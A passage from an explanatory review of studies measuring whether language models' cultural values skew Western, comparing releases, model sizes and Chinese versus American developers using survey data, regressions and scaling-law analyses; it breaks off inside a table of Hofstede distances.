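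The team later repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions translated into Spanish, and MacAndrew reports that the results stayed largely the same. This suggests that the Western lean wasn't a quirk of one early model, though "largely the same" could cover a modest reduction in the skew. Spanish is also a fairly weak test of whether English caused the lean, since it too is the language of a Western European country.

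Atari also described early results from his current laboratory, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, that seem to conflict with GPT-4o's success in representing Jordan. Models were mostly right about moral values in the United States, Belgium and Germany, but quite wrong, in systematic ways, about those in Egypt and Turkey. Both results could be correct, because the two groups measured different things. Atari's laboratory asked about moral values, while Tao and colleagues measured a position on a map, which a model can get right if its errors cancel out.

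The Economist ran a larger test on more recent models, according to a June 2026 report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The magazine put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 of the best-performing models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and other developers, and placed the answers on the cultural map. Almost all the models landed in the secular and self-expressive region, and some were further in that direction than Sweden, which is among the most liberal countries in the survey.

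Almost none of the 25 models were near the middle of the map, where some should have appeared if commercial models had moved well away from Western values. This is the strongest evidence that the skew was still there in 2026. It is weaker evidence on whether the skew had become smaller, because the test compares models at one date and Mediafax doesn't give separate positions for older and newer releases from the same company.

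The one notable exception was Talkie, a model trained only on works published before 1931. Its answers were much more conservative than those of the other models, but less traditional than the prevailing values in some Latin American and African countries today.

Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the survey itself may be largely responsible for the Western result. Talkie's result counts against this, because if the survey were largely responsible, Talkie should have landed near Sweden too. But Talkie probably differs from the other models in more than the age of its text. Far less text survives from before 1931 than from the years since, so Talkie is presumably much smaller, and its developers may have post-trained it differently.

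Talkie is also weak evidence about how values change from one commercial release to the next. Its training text is almost a century older than that of its rivals, while the training text of successive commercial models usually differs in age by a year or two. Even if a model's values follow those of the period its text comes from, a year or two of newer text would probably shift them only slightly.

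A model's place on the map also doesn't determine how it will talk about politics. Mediafax describes a separate experiment in which The Washington Post asked several chatbots about American and international politics. OpenAI's models most often gave answers close to the Democratic Party's positions, while Claude and Gemini gave more balanced answers and set out arguments from different sides. Yet The Economist's test included OpenAI, Claude and Gemini models, and nearly every model tested landed in the same region of the map. A company could therefore make its chatbot more even-handed in conversation without changing the answers it gives when a survey requires it to choose.

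### Why the studies don't form a trend line

Within one study, a GPT model was beside Sweden in 2023 and its successor had moved inward to Finland by 2024, so models seem to have become less Western for a while. By 2026 some models were beyond Sweden, which makes them appear more extreme than before. But this second comparison is between The Economist's test and that of Tao and colleagues, and several things besides the models may have changed between the two.

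GPT-4o's position beside Finland may depend partly on the instruction. Tao and colleagues gave each model a human role, but another team might give none or ask for the model's own opinion. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, changing only the tone moved one model by more than two map units, so a different instruction could easily have put GPT-4o elsewhere.

Studies also use different human baselines. Tao and colleagues averaged surveys from 2005 to 2022 across 107 countries and territories, whereas Atari's team used 65 nations and only the 2017–2022 wave. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton thesis, places eight models on the cultural map and uses eight benchmark countries. With so few, the choice of countries can determine the average. GPT-4o's mean distance was 0.38 from Finland, Andorra, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Luxembourg, and 4.02 from Jordan, Libya and Ghana.

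Studies can even use different axes. Atari's two dimensions came from a much broader set of questions than the ten behind the cultural map, so distances in his study can't be compared with those of Tao and colleagues. ChatGPT was closest to Germany and Britain in his study, while GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, Norway and Denmark in theirs. This difference may come entirely from the questions, so it doesn't show that OpenAI moved its model from Germany toward Scandinavia.

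Tao and colleagues and Nguyen and Ahmad both tested GPT-4o, but one shared model isn't enough to link their results reliably. When a statistical office changes how it calculates a price index, economists usually link the old and new series by calculating one period both ways. GPT-4o's results could in principle provide a similar link, but only if the change of method affected all models by about the same amount, and even a change of tone affects some models far more than others. A reliable link would require a whole set of old models in the new test, which is hardly less work than testing all the generations together.

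### Three pairs of recent releases

*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, by researchers at Ghent University, tests older and newer releases together. It covers nine commercial models but counts ten, because it includes one Mistral model twice, at different levels of reasoning effort. Three pairs are successive releases in the same family: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3 and V4, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

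The Ghent researchers compared the models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, conducted in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose it over the World Values Survey partly because they expect models to have memorized the latter's questions and published results. They used 47 questions on subjects such as trust, climate change, European unification and the rights of gay men and lesbians. Twenty-one of these come from a questionnaire on Schwartz's basic values, in which respondents say how similar they are to a person described in each question.

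Each model answered every question 20 times, in English and without any instruction to play a human role. The researchers took its most common answer and compared it with each respondent's:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

They then averaged the scores over the questions that all the models had answered. A higher score means that the model's answers are closer to people's. The table shows each model's average score over all respondents, the standard deviation of the countries' average scores (a measure of how unequally the model fits them) and the share of all its answers that were refusals.

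| Releases | Mean score | Deviation between countries | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | 0.591 → 0.581 | 0.0247 → 0.0249 | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 → V4 | 0.611 → 0.608 | 0.0234 → 0.0231 | 1.7% → 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.7 | 0.703 → 0.745 | 0.0315 → 0.0205 | 8.5% → 20.8% |

The newer GPT and DeepSeek models were no closer to Europeans than the older ones, and their fit varied just as much from country to country. The small declines in their mean scores aren't worth interpreting, because GPT's is about a tenth of a point on an eleven-point scale and the Ghent researchers tried only one wording of each question. DeepSeek V4 was also less consistent than V3, giving the same answer all 20 times on 15% of the questions, compared with 28% for V3.

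Claude changed much more. Opus 4.7 was closer to people on average than Opus 4.6, and the deviation between countries fell by about a third. We would expect both changes if the skew were shrinking.

However, the researchers note that Opus 4.7 tends to choose the middle of the scale, which can improve both numbers even if the model has learned nothing about Bulgarians. On a scale from 0 to 10, an answer of 5 is at most five points from anyone's answer, compared with up to nine points for an answer of 9. If people's answers were spread evenly over the options, a model that always chose the middle would score about 0.75, almost exactly Opus 4.7's score. Mistral Large, the only other model that tends to choose the middle, had the lowest deviation between countries of all ten models, and Opus 4.7 had the second lowest.

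Opus 4.7 also refused more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. Together with the middling answers, this suggests that it had become more reticent, not that its answers had come to reflect the views of Europeans who disagreed with Opus 4.6. That may still be an improvement for a user in Sofia, since a neutral answer at least doesn't reflect Swedish views. But people who call for more diverse training data hope for a different kind of change.

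By the same arithmetic, a model that picked at random would score about 0.67 if people's answers were evenly spread. Both GPT models, both DeepSeek models and both versions of Mistral Medium scored lower, between 0.58 and 0.61. Real answers aren't evenly spread, so the benchmark is rough, but scores this low mean that the models often chose an option far from most people's answers. This could be partly because the models weren't given a human role. When a question describes someone and asks "how much each person is or is not like you", a model may give an answer that has little to do with values. If so, the low average scores aren't good evidence of how Western these models are.

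The differences between countries are better evidence, because an odd answer from a model affects its score with every country. Averaged over the ten models, scores were highest for people in Sweden and lowest for people in Bulgaria, a difference of 0.09, or about one point per question on an eleven-point scale. Scandinavian and central European countries generally had high scores, and some Balkan and Baltic countries had low ones. So the pattern other researchers have found worldwide also appears within Europe, on a newer survey with mostly different questions.

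The skew also appears among social groups. The models were closer to people with more education and higher incomes, and closer to Protestants than to Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians, by 0.051. The differences between countries hardly changed when the Ghent researchers reweighted each country's respondents to match the social make-up of the whole sample. For GPT-5.5, for example, the deviation between countries fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Sweden's better score therefore does not seem to come merely from having more graduates and fewer poor or religious people than Bulgaria.

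How much a person's country matters depends on what counts as a value. On the full set of questions, country explained 28% of the variation in people's closeness to Claude Opus 4.6, 7% for Mistral Large and between 15% and 22% for the other models. On the 21 questions about basic values, it explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. Much of the national skew in these models therefore seems to come from attitudes to practical and political matters, and less from abstract values such as security or benevolence. The study may understate the skew on those matters, because the researchers left out eight questions that at least one model wouldn't answer, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions.

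The OpenAI and Ghent studies together cover seven steps from one release to the next. The newer model was closer to people in three and further away in four, though some of the changes were tiny. Random changes would give about the same split, and one of the three improvements is Opus 4.7's. Neither study can show whether GPT-5.5 is closer to Jordan than GPT-4o was. The Ghent study doesn't include Jordan, Libya or Ghana, and the OpenAI study, which does, has no model newer than May 2024.

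## Do larger models in the same family show less skew?

Successive commercial releases differ in more than size, so a series of open-weight models released together in several sizes gives a cleaner test of the effect of size. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared two such series with successive OpenAI releases. The larger open models often matched people's survey answers better than the smaller ones, but they weren't reliably less skewed toward American values.

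The study covers nine models: Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters; three sizes of OLMo 2, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the research institute AI2; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Even the Gemma models differ in more than size. Google trained the two smaller ones partly to imitate a more capable model, a method called distillation, and trained the largest without distillation.

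### From imagined interviews to an alignment score

Rystrøm and colleagues wanted to avoid the forced choices that Röttger and colleagues had criticized, so they never ask a model for its own opinion. Their method has five steps:

1. The model reads a scenario in which a researcher interviews ten "representative citizens" about a topic, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and writes a short summary of each interview. The prompt is in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and names no country.
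2. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, labels each summary as for, against or neither. The score for the topic is the share in favour among those that take a side. With seven for, one against and two unclear, it is 7/8, or 0.875.
3. The researchers calculate the same share for people, from the merged World Values Survey and European Values Study.
4. They compare the two sets of shares with a Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the population put the topics in the same order of support and 0 if the orders are unrelated. This correlation is the model's alignment with that population.
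5. They use a regression to test whether alignment rises with multilingual capability, meaning the model's average score on standard tests in the language of the prompt.

They collected 300 responses per model in each language and kept 111 to 299 after discarding those in the wrong format or language. They also labelled 200 statements by hand and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91%.

The prompt names no country, so the result is close to a default answer. It is not quite the same because the model is describing other people, and a model that would give liberal advice can still write a convincing conservative interviewee.

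The alignment score also differs from cultural distance because it is a rank correlation, which depends on the order of the shares and not on their size. If 80%, 60% and 40% of Danes support three policies and a model's figures are 100%, 80% and 60%, the correlation is 1, though the model is 20 points too high on each. Alignment can therefore rise while the model stays just as far from Denmark on the cultural map.

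Higher alignment with one country doesn't imply less skew either. Most pairs of countries that Rystrøm and colleagues studied correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, probably because people in most places condemn some things, such as bribery, much more than others. A model that learned only this shared ranking would become better aligned with every country, but the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched countries could stay the same. The highest alignment scores were about 0.7, so even the best model matched a population only about as well as a rather dissimilar country would, although model alignment and similarity between countries were measured with different kinds of correlation.

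### Capability helped some families in some languages

The regression has the following form:

alignment = a + b × self-consistency + c × capability + error

The term a is a separate starting level for each model, included because answers from one model resemble each other. The slope b can differ between languages, and c can differ between languages and families. A positive c means that, at the same self-consistency, the more capable models in a family are better aligned than the less capable ones.

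The table gives c for the three families and the number of models that were closer to the United States than to the countries where people natively speak the language of the prompt. For English, those countries include Britain and Kenya. "n.s." marks slopes that aren't statistically significant. The last two rows come from an earlier preprint, which covered only Gemma and the OpenAI models.

| | English | Portuguese | Danish | Dutch |
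|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, Gemma | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Slope, OLMo | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Slope, OpenAI | −0.24 | −0.30 | 0.05 (n.s.) | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Models closer to the US | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Preprint: slope, OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.19 |
| Preprint: models closer to the US | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

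Gemma is the only family in which more capable models were better aligned in all four languages, and this may be largely due to its smallest model. On the English tests that Rystrøm and colleagues list in their preprint, the Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters average 37%, 62% and 69%, so most of the gain in capability is between the two smaller models. They also report that alignment with most English-speaking countries stagnated or fell between 9 and 27 billion parameters.

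The negative OpenAI slopes represent smaller declines in alignment than they appear to. GPT-3.5-turbo averages 60% on the English tests, while GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o both average 88%. If capability runs from 0 to 1 in the regression, a slope of −0.24 means that alignment fell by about 0.07 between the older model and its two successors. Because the two successors have nearly equal scores, the slope doesn't show a trend over three releases.

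The study's best evidence on skew is its comparison with the United States, which shows whether a model fits one population better than another. Rystrøm and colleagues found no consistent or significant change in this American tilt with size within any of the three families. The smallest Gemma model had a stronger tilt than most in every language except Dutch, but the tilt showed no clear progression beyond that. All four languages are Western European in origin, so the study can't show whether larger models fit people in Jordan or Pakistan better.

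### The same models, with the opposite result

In the preprint, capability had a small positive effect on the OpenAI models' alignment in English and a negative one in Dutch. In the published version, the effect is negative in English and there is none in Dutch. The results for American tilt changed even more between the two versions. The number of models with the tilt went from none to all in Portuguese, and from five out of six to none in Dutch. The preprint reported that Gemma's tilt in Dutch fell steadily with size, which would have been the study's clearest sign of shrinking skew, but in the published version Gemma has no tilt in Dutch at any size.

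The most likely cause is the change in the model used to label the interviews. The preprint used GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers replaced it with GPT-4.1-mini after testing different labelling prompts and models against their own judgement, and they gave the new model an example statement for and against each topic. The highest alignment scores rose from about 0.4 to about 0.7. Many random errors in the old labels would explain this rise, although the addition of OLMo could also have contributed. The researchers also changed how they measured self-consistency and let its effect vary by language.

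The published figures are more trustworthy because the researchers checked the labels by hand. But changing the software that reads the answers, along with some of the statistics, reversed the apparent direction of progress in English. Researchers who use one language model to score another should probably repeat the analysis with a second scoring model before reporting a trend.

### Steadier answers look better aligned

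A larger model can score higher just because it answers less randomly. Rystrøm and colleagues measured self-consistency by correlating a model's scores across repeated answers on the same topics and correcting for labeling errors. When they resampled the human survey, they got values between 0.66 and 0.84. The models' values were generally lower, especially in languages other than English.

Random variation lowers any correlation. If the answers consist of a stable part plus independent noise, and the human figures are accurate, the expected alignment is

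observed correlation = true correlation × √(self-consistency)

This is a standard formula for ordinary correlations and holds only roughly for rank correlations. Suppose the stable part of a model's answers correlates with Danish opinion at 0.8. If the model's self-consistency is 0.25, its measured alignment will be about 0.40. If a larger version holds exactly the same values but has a self-consistency of 0.64, its measured alignment will be about 0.64. A researcher who ignored self-consistency would mistake this difference for a big cultural improvement.

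The preprint's results suggest that this effect is large. Depending on the language, b is between 0.405 and 0.723, so an increase of 0.1 in self-consistency goes with an increase of about 0.04 to 0.07 in alignment. In Portuguese, for example, GPT-4-turbo was much better aligned than GPT-3.5-turbo, but GPT-4o fell back to roughly GPT-3.5-turbo's level. The models' self-consistency rose and fell in much the same way.

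Including self-consistency in the regression removes some of this distortion, which makes Gemma's positive slopes more credible. Some distortion may remain, because the regression adds a fixed amount of alignment for each unit of self-consistency, whereas noise multiplies the true correlation by a factor that changes nonlinearly with self-consistency. The adjustment could also remove some genuine improvement, since a larger model may answer more consistently because it encodes more information about what Danes think.

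The comparison with the United States has no such correction, and noise has the opposite effect here, shrinking the measured skew. Suppose that a model's stable answers correlate at 0.8 with American opinion and 0.7 with Danish opinion. With a self-consistency of 0.25, the measured correlations are 0.40 and 0.35, a gap of 0.05. With a self-consistency of 0.64, they are 0.64 and 0.56, a gap of 0.08. The steadier model appears more American although its values are the same. Larger models' steadier answers could therefore hide a real decline in skew, so the lack of a trend in the American tilt is weaker evidence against progress than it seems.

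Researchers could avoid much of this problem by averaging many responses on each topic before calculating a correlation. The random variation would then mostly cancel out in both small and large models.

### Does the benefit stop at some level of ability?

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a capability threshold may explain why Gemma improved and the GPT models didn't. A very weak model can't follow the instructions properly and may know little about other societies, so more capability improves its alignment. Above that threshold, these problems matter less than the preferences of developers and of the people who rate answers during post-training, so extra capability does little for alignment.

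The Danish results fit this idea. On the Danish tests in the preprint, Google's three Gemma models average 30%, 61% and 66%, and the OpenAI models average 67%, 74% and 74%. Alignment rises with capability among the Gemma models but not among the OpenAI models, as it would with a threshold around 66%. But the same pattern would appear without a threshold if the two companies trained their models differently.

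OLMo provides mixed evidence. Its alignment improved with capability in Danish and Dutch but not in English or Portuguese. The hypothesis predicts the lack of improvement in English, because a family trained mostly on English text should pass the threshold in English first. The Portuguese result is harder to explain, unless the OLMo models are much better at Portuguese than at Danish.

In the preprint, Rystrøm and colleagues propose Qwen2.5 as a test, because Alibaba released it in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. If they are right, alignment should rise over the smaller sizes and then level off, and it should level off at a larger size in languages that the family handles less well. Testing the base models would also help, because if post-training causes the levelling-off, they should keep improving at sizes where their post-trained versions no longer do. Nguyen and Ahmad tested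 three Qwen2.5 sizes and found no steady trend on the cultural map, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters.

### Size changes the answers, but in which direction?

Researchers had noticed earlier that different sizes of one model can express quite different values. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, gave Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey to six chat models, including Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen with 14 and 72 billion. Each model answered every question ten times as each of 54 invented people, who differed in nationality, age and sex. The researchers then measured how far apart two models' answers were, relative to the differences between the nine countries in Hofstede's human data.

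Zhong and colleagues concluded that a model's size mattered more to its values than its family. Pairs of models with very different values often had very different scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Since Meta trained all the Llama 2 models on the same data, the researchers attributed the differences in values to ability. But models with similar MMLU scores didn't always have similar values, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

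This is evidence that size affects the answers, but not that it makes them less skewed. The distance between a small model and a large one doesn't show which is closer to a country such as Egypt. Some of the distance may not reflect values. When Zhong and colleagues changed only the order of the answer options, Qwen-14B's answers moved by 1.03 times the typical difference between countries, and Qwen-72B's moved by 0.48 times.

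*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* covers a wider range of sizes. It compares four InternVL3 models, which process images as well as text and have from 1 to 38 billion parameters. The values that the models attributed to people didn't match survey data much better as size increased. At every size, the models ranked socioeconomic groups by their attitudes to authority in an order that conflicted with the survey's, and the smallest model had the order exactly backwards.

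### Do the gaps close as everyone's score improves?

A model's average score can improve while some groups fall further behind. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) made this objection to scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's error falls as developers use more data, parameters or computation. According to the paper, a law fitted to an overall score can hide persistently poor performance for particular communities, and those communities may not agree that the score measures what matters.

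Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, turned the objection into something measurable. An ordinary scaling law describes error E as a function of scale F:

E(F) = αF^(−β)

Here α sets the initial level of error and β the speed of improvement. Held and colleagues fit a law to the ratio between a group's error and that of a baseline group, which is usually the one that current practice favours:

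G(F) = E_group(F) / E_baseline(F) = γF^(Δβ), where Δβ = β_baseline − β_group

If Δβ is negative, the group is improving faster than the baseline and the gap is closing. If it is positive, the gap is widening even though both errors are falling. Testing a single model shows the size of the gap but not whether it is closing or widening, and two groups with equal errors in that model may have unequal errors in larger ones.

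Held and colleagues estimated these slopes by training 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections. They used between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations per model and kept the design the same, which isolates the effect of scale much better than any comparison of commercial releases.

Gaps between academic subjects mostly closed as models grew. With one of the text collections, the smallest models did 29% worse, measured by error, on MMLU's humanities questions than on its science and engineering questions. For the largest models, the gap was within 5% for every subject.

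Held and colleagues measured how well the models predicted written English from different countries, and found that scale narrowed the gap with American English for some countries and widened it for others. For each tenfold increase in computation, Canadian English caught up by 0.3 to 0.5%, Singaporean English stayed roughly level, Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3 to 0.8% and Sri Lankan English by 0.5 to 0.9%. In one collection, the gaps for Nigerian and Singaporean English were within a point of each other in the smallest models, but the largest models were about 5% worse on Nigerian than on American English and 2% worse on Singaporean. Models improved faster on English from countries that had more English speakers online when researchers compiled the samples, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties.

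The number of parameters, not the amount of text, seems to have caused these changes. The gaps changed in much the same way when Held and colleagues enlarged the model and kept the text fixed. When they instead gave a fixed model more text of the same kind, all varieties improved in parallel. They didn't test adding more text from Nigeria, which might well have had a different effect.

These results show that scale has no general tendency to equalize groups. They don't show that cultural skew grows with size, because predicting Nigerian English isn't the same as holding Nigerian values. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and the slopes may not continue at larger scales.

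The same approach could work for values if researchers had errors by country for many model sizes. They would need to report absolute gaps as well as ratios, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model's error is 1.00 for Canada and 1.10 for Nigeria, and a larger model's errors are 0.50 and 0.56. The ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.12, so Nigeria falls further behind in relative terms, but the absolute gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. Someone in Nigeria might reasonably care more about the absolute gap. Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because small differences in prediction error can lead to large differences in usefulness.

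### Knowing about a culture and answering like it by default

Larger models predict the views of people in different societies more accurately. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 of these controlled models on the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a group by country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and urban or rural residence, and the model had to predict that group's answers. The prediction error fell steadily as computation increased, and computation accounted for 85% of the variation between models. Only Canada is Western among the 17 countries and territories tested, so the improvement wasn't confined to rich Western societies.

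They also tested 35 larger base models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Performance on most opinion tasks improved with scale, but it improved more slowly on tasks involving groups that English web text underrepresents. A model's general ability also poorly predicted how well it simulated these groups. This pattern resembles the result for Nigerian English, but it concerns values.

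A model can become more accurate on average without becoming more equally accurate across countries. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* measures equality as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across countries divided by its mean accuracy. Across 59 countries, simulations were more accurate for richer and more technologically advanced ones. Changing the prompt or training the model further often raised average accuracy without making it more equal. The study doesn't isolate model size, but increasing it could easily have the same effect.

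Two studies of models' internal workings also suggest that models have cultural knowledge that may not show in their default answers, the ones they give when a prompt names no country. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how similarly a model represents two countries with how similar their survey answers are. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, while the correlation between geographic distance and survey similarity was 0.25. The models have therefore learned a good deal about which societies resemble each other.

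*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tests knowledge of mythology, which has right answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier (a probe) to identify the correct culture from a model's internal activity, then checked whether the model could also state it. In the Llama 3 family, between about 1 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's score rose from 0.79 to 0.88 and the score for stated answers rose from 0.09 to 0.25. The gap between the two scores shrank with size in all five families tested at several sizes, but it didn't close in any. A probe can detect information the model doesn't use, so its score shouldn't be treated as the model's true answer. Still, if models often fail to state even facts they encode, there is little reason to expect encoded knowledge about Ghanaian values to change their default answers.

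This distinction also applies to Gemma's improvement. Rystrøm and colleagues asked for ten "representative citizens", and a model that knows more about Danish opinion will write more realistic interviews in Danish. Its alignment can therefore rise even if its own advice on divorce or abortion doesn't change.

Scale could even make a model's default answers more skewed, because a better base model reproduces the views in its training text more faithfully. Suppose 70% of writers who discuss divorce in the training text approve of it, compared with 40% of people worldwide. A small model that has learned very little may be close to random, with 50% approval. When the prompt gives no clue about the speaker, a larger model moves toward 70%, further from the worldwide 40%. If the prompt mentions an elderly farmer in Pakistan, the larger model can use that clue to answer much more accurately than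 the small one.

OpenAI's early models fit this account fairly well. Naming a country reduced errors much more in GPT-4 and later models, but GPT-4o's default was as far from the world's countries on average as GPT-3's. The models also went through different post-training, so comparing them can't confirm the account. If the account is right, making a model larger won't bring its default closer to most of the world's population. Developers would have to change the mix of views in the training text, or use post-training to move the default away from that mix.

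## Does more non-Western training data, or a non-Western developer, change the values?

The simplest explanation of cultural skew is that a model's values follow the mix of text it learned from. Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) state this hypothesis strongly in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, calling models "statistical mirrors of their cultural corpora" (collections of text). Their evidence is weak. They report that GPT-4 gave individualist answers and a Chinese model gave collectivist ones, but they asked each question only once, and their method section doesn't make clear which Chinese model they used.

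The hypothesis predicts that models from Chinese companies, which have presumably learned from more Chinese text, will answer more like Chinese people than American models do. Arabic models' answers should be closer to those of people in Jordan or Egypt, and a model that learned from many languages should match many countries more evenly. Talkie, which learned only from text published before 1931, is some evidence that very different text can produce different values. But Chinese developers also use a lot of English text, so their models might differ only slightly from American ones.

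A developer's country could also affect a model's values because the company decides which text to keep and what a good answer looks like, and it has to obey local law. China, for example, requires domestic models to embed socialist values. If Chinese models answered like Chinese people, it would be hard to tell whether the training text or the company was responsible.

### Ten Chinese models and ten American ones

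The largest direct test is *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It compared ten models from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, with ten from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The study includes some successive releases, but it mainly compares models by country rather than by generation.

Each model answered two questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 has 36 statements about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The second questionnaire has 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which ask respondents to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants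 for the first questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants for the second.

The models answered in English and in Chinese, and in each language they did so with no nationality, as a Chinese person and as an American. Haslett and colleagues repeated every combination 20 times. They then measured similarity as follows:

1. Average the model's 20 answers to each question.
2. Subtract each respondent's own average rating and divide by the standard deviation of their ratings, treating the model as one more respondent.
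3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the model's list of ratings, a, and each person's, b: Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

Since the second step gives every list an average of zero, the result equals an ordinary correlation. It is 1 if the model and the person have the same pattern of ratings and 0 if their patterns are unrelated. Like the rank correlation that Rystrøm and colleagues used, it is unaffected by how permissive a respondent is overall.

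A regression then separates the nationality of the participants from the origin of the models:

similarity = b₀ + b₁N + b₂O + b₃(N × O) + error

N is 0.5 for Chinese participants and −0.5 for American ones, and O is 0.5 for Chinese models and −0.5 for American ones. The coefficient b₁ is therefore the models' average similarity to Chinese participants minus their average similarity to American ones, and b₃ is how much larger that difference is for Chinese models than for American models. If Chinese models shared the values of Chinese people, b₃ would be large and positive.

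On the WVS questions, b₁ was −0.30 and b₃ was 0.03. American models were therefore closer to Americans than to Chinese people by about 0.315. Chinese models were also closer to Americans, by about 0.285, so the gap was only about a tenth smaller. On the moral questionnaire, all the models were again closer to Americans, and the developer's country made no significant difference (p > 0.7).

For the main comparison, Haslett and colleagues matched Chinese participants with the models' answers in Chinese and American participants with the models' answers in English, so this result doesn't come from asking everything in English. Matching the languages should have helped the models resemble both populations.

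However, five models, including DeepSeek-V2 and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, dropped out because they refused at least one WVS question all 20 times when given no nationality. That left eight Chinese models and seven American ones. More models answered when given a nationality, so only three dropped out of the persona analysis, and the lean toward Americans remained.

The size of the lean toward Americans on the moral questionnaire is harder to interpret, because even the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. This could happen if Chinese participants differ more from one another, since almost any set of answers would then match them less well. Still, Haslett and colleagues found that the lean was substantially greater in each of the 20 models than in the Chinese averages. The WVS result doesn't have this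 problem, because the Chinese averages there were closer to individual Chinese participants than to individual Americans.

The language of the questions mattered more than the developer's country. In the WVS analysis that included personas, similarity was 0.042 higher when the language matched the participants' nationality, 0.038 higher when the persona did, and only 0.008 higher when the developer's country did.

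### Which answers make the models look American?

Haslett and colleagues removed one WVS question at a time and recalculated the difference, which was 0.278 in this analysis. Removing the question about homosexuality reduced it by 0.028, corporal punishment by 0.025, casual sex by 0.019, and claiming government benefits illegitimately by 0.018. The reductions for abortion and divorce were smaller. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment and illegitimate benefit claims as less justifiable.

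Haslett and colleagues trace the lean to "a few questions", but no single question accounts for more than about a tenth of it. The four questions with the largest effects would explain only a third, even if their effects added up. Much of the lean must come from smaller differences across the other questions or from combinations of questions.

The answers about homosexuality are also the ones that most directly contradict the training-mix hypothesis, because Chinese models on average rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

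On the moral questionnaire, the statements about care contributed most to the models' lean toward American answers. American participants and the models rated care higher than any other concern, while Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. Removing the care statements reduced the lean from 0.175 to 0.119. Removing the statements about authority or loyalty increased it, so the models' answers to those must have been relatively close to Chinese ones.

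### Learning from other models

One possible explanation is distillation, or training a model to imitate a stronger one. Haslett and colleagues mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek used outputs from GPT models, and anecdotes in which DeepSeek's model identified itself as GPT-4. A model that learns to answer as GPT-4 does may acquire GPT-4's values along with its abilities, however much Chinese text its developer used in pre-training.

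Haslett and colleagues point out that distillation can't explain why the first model had American values. They look to the web for an explanation. About half of it is in English, according to estimates from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Chinese and American companies both need as much text as they can get, so both may end up training on largely English text.

They also suggest that post-training may be responsible. Developers commonly train models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is closely related to the questionnaire's idea of care. This fits the high care ratings, but it doesn't explain why a model would find casual sex justifiable, unless the developer assumed a liberal view of what counts as harm.

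All of this is speculation, as Haslett and colleagues say, because even companies that release their models openly, such as Meta and DeepSeek, don't reveal their training data. Researchers could still test for distillation without that data. If DeepSeek learned its values from GPT-4, its answers should resemble GPT-4's even on questions where GPT-4's answers differ from Americans'. There is less reason to expect that resemblance if both models learned from similar text.

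### DeepSeek and Hofstede's survey

A second study also found no sign of Chinese values in DeepSeek's models. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models with Hofstede's 24-question survey, which measures six dimensions of national culture: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, motivation to achieve, avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation and indulgence. The models answered as "an average person", and the table shows results from prompts that named no country. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences between a model's scores and a country's.

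| Model | To US, in English | To China, in English | To US, in Chinese | To China, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 191.75 | 127.75 | 185.25 | 227.75 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 215.5 | 136.5 | 186 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 240 | 182.75 | 89.25 |
| GPT-5 | 76.75 | 222.75 | 98.5 | 213 |
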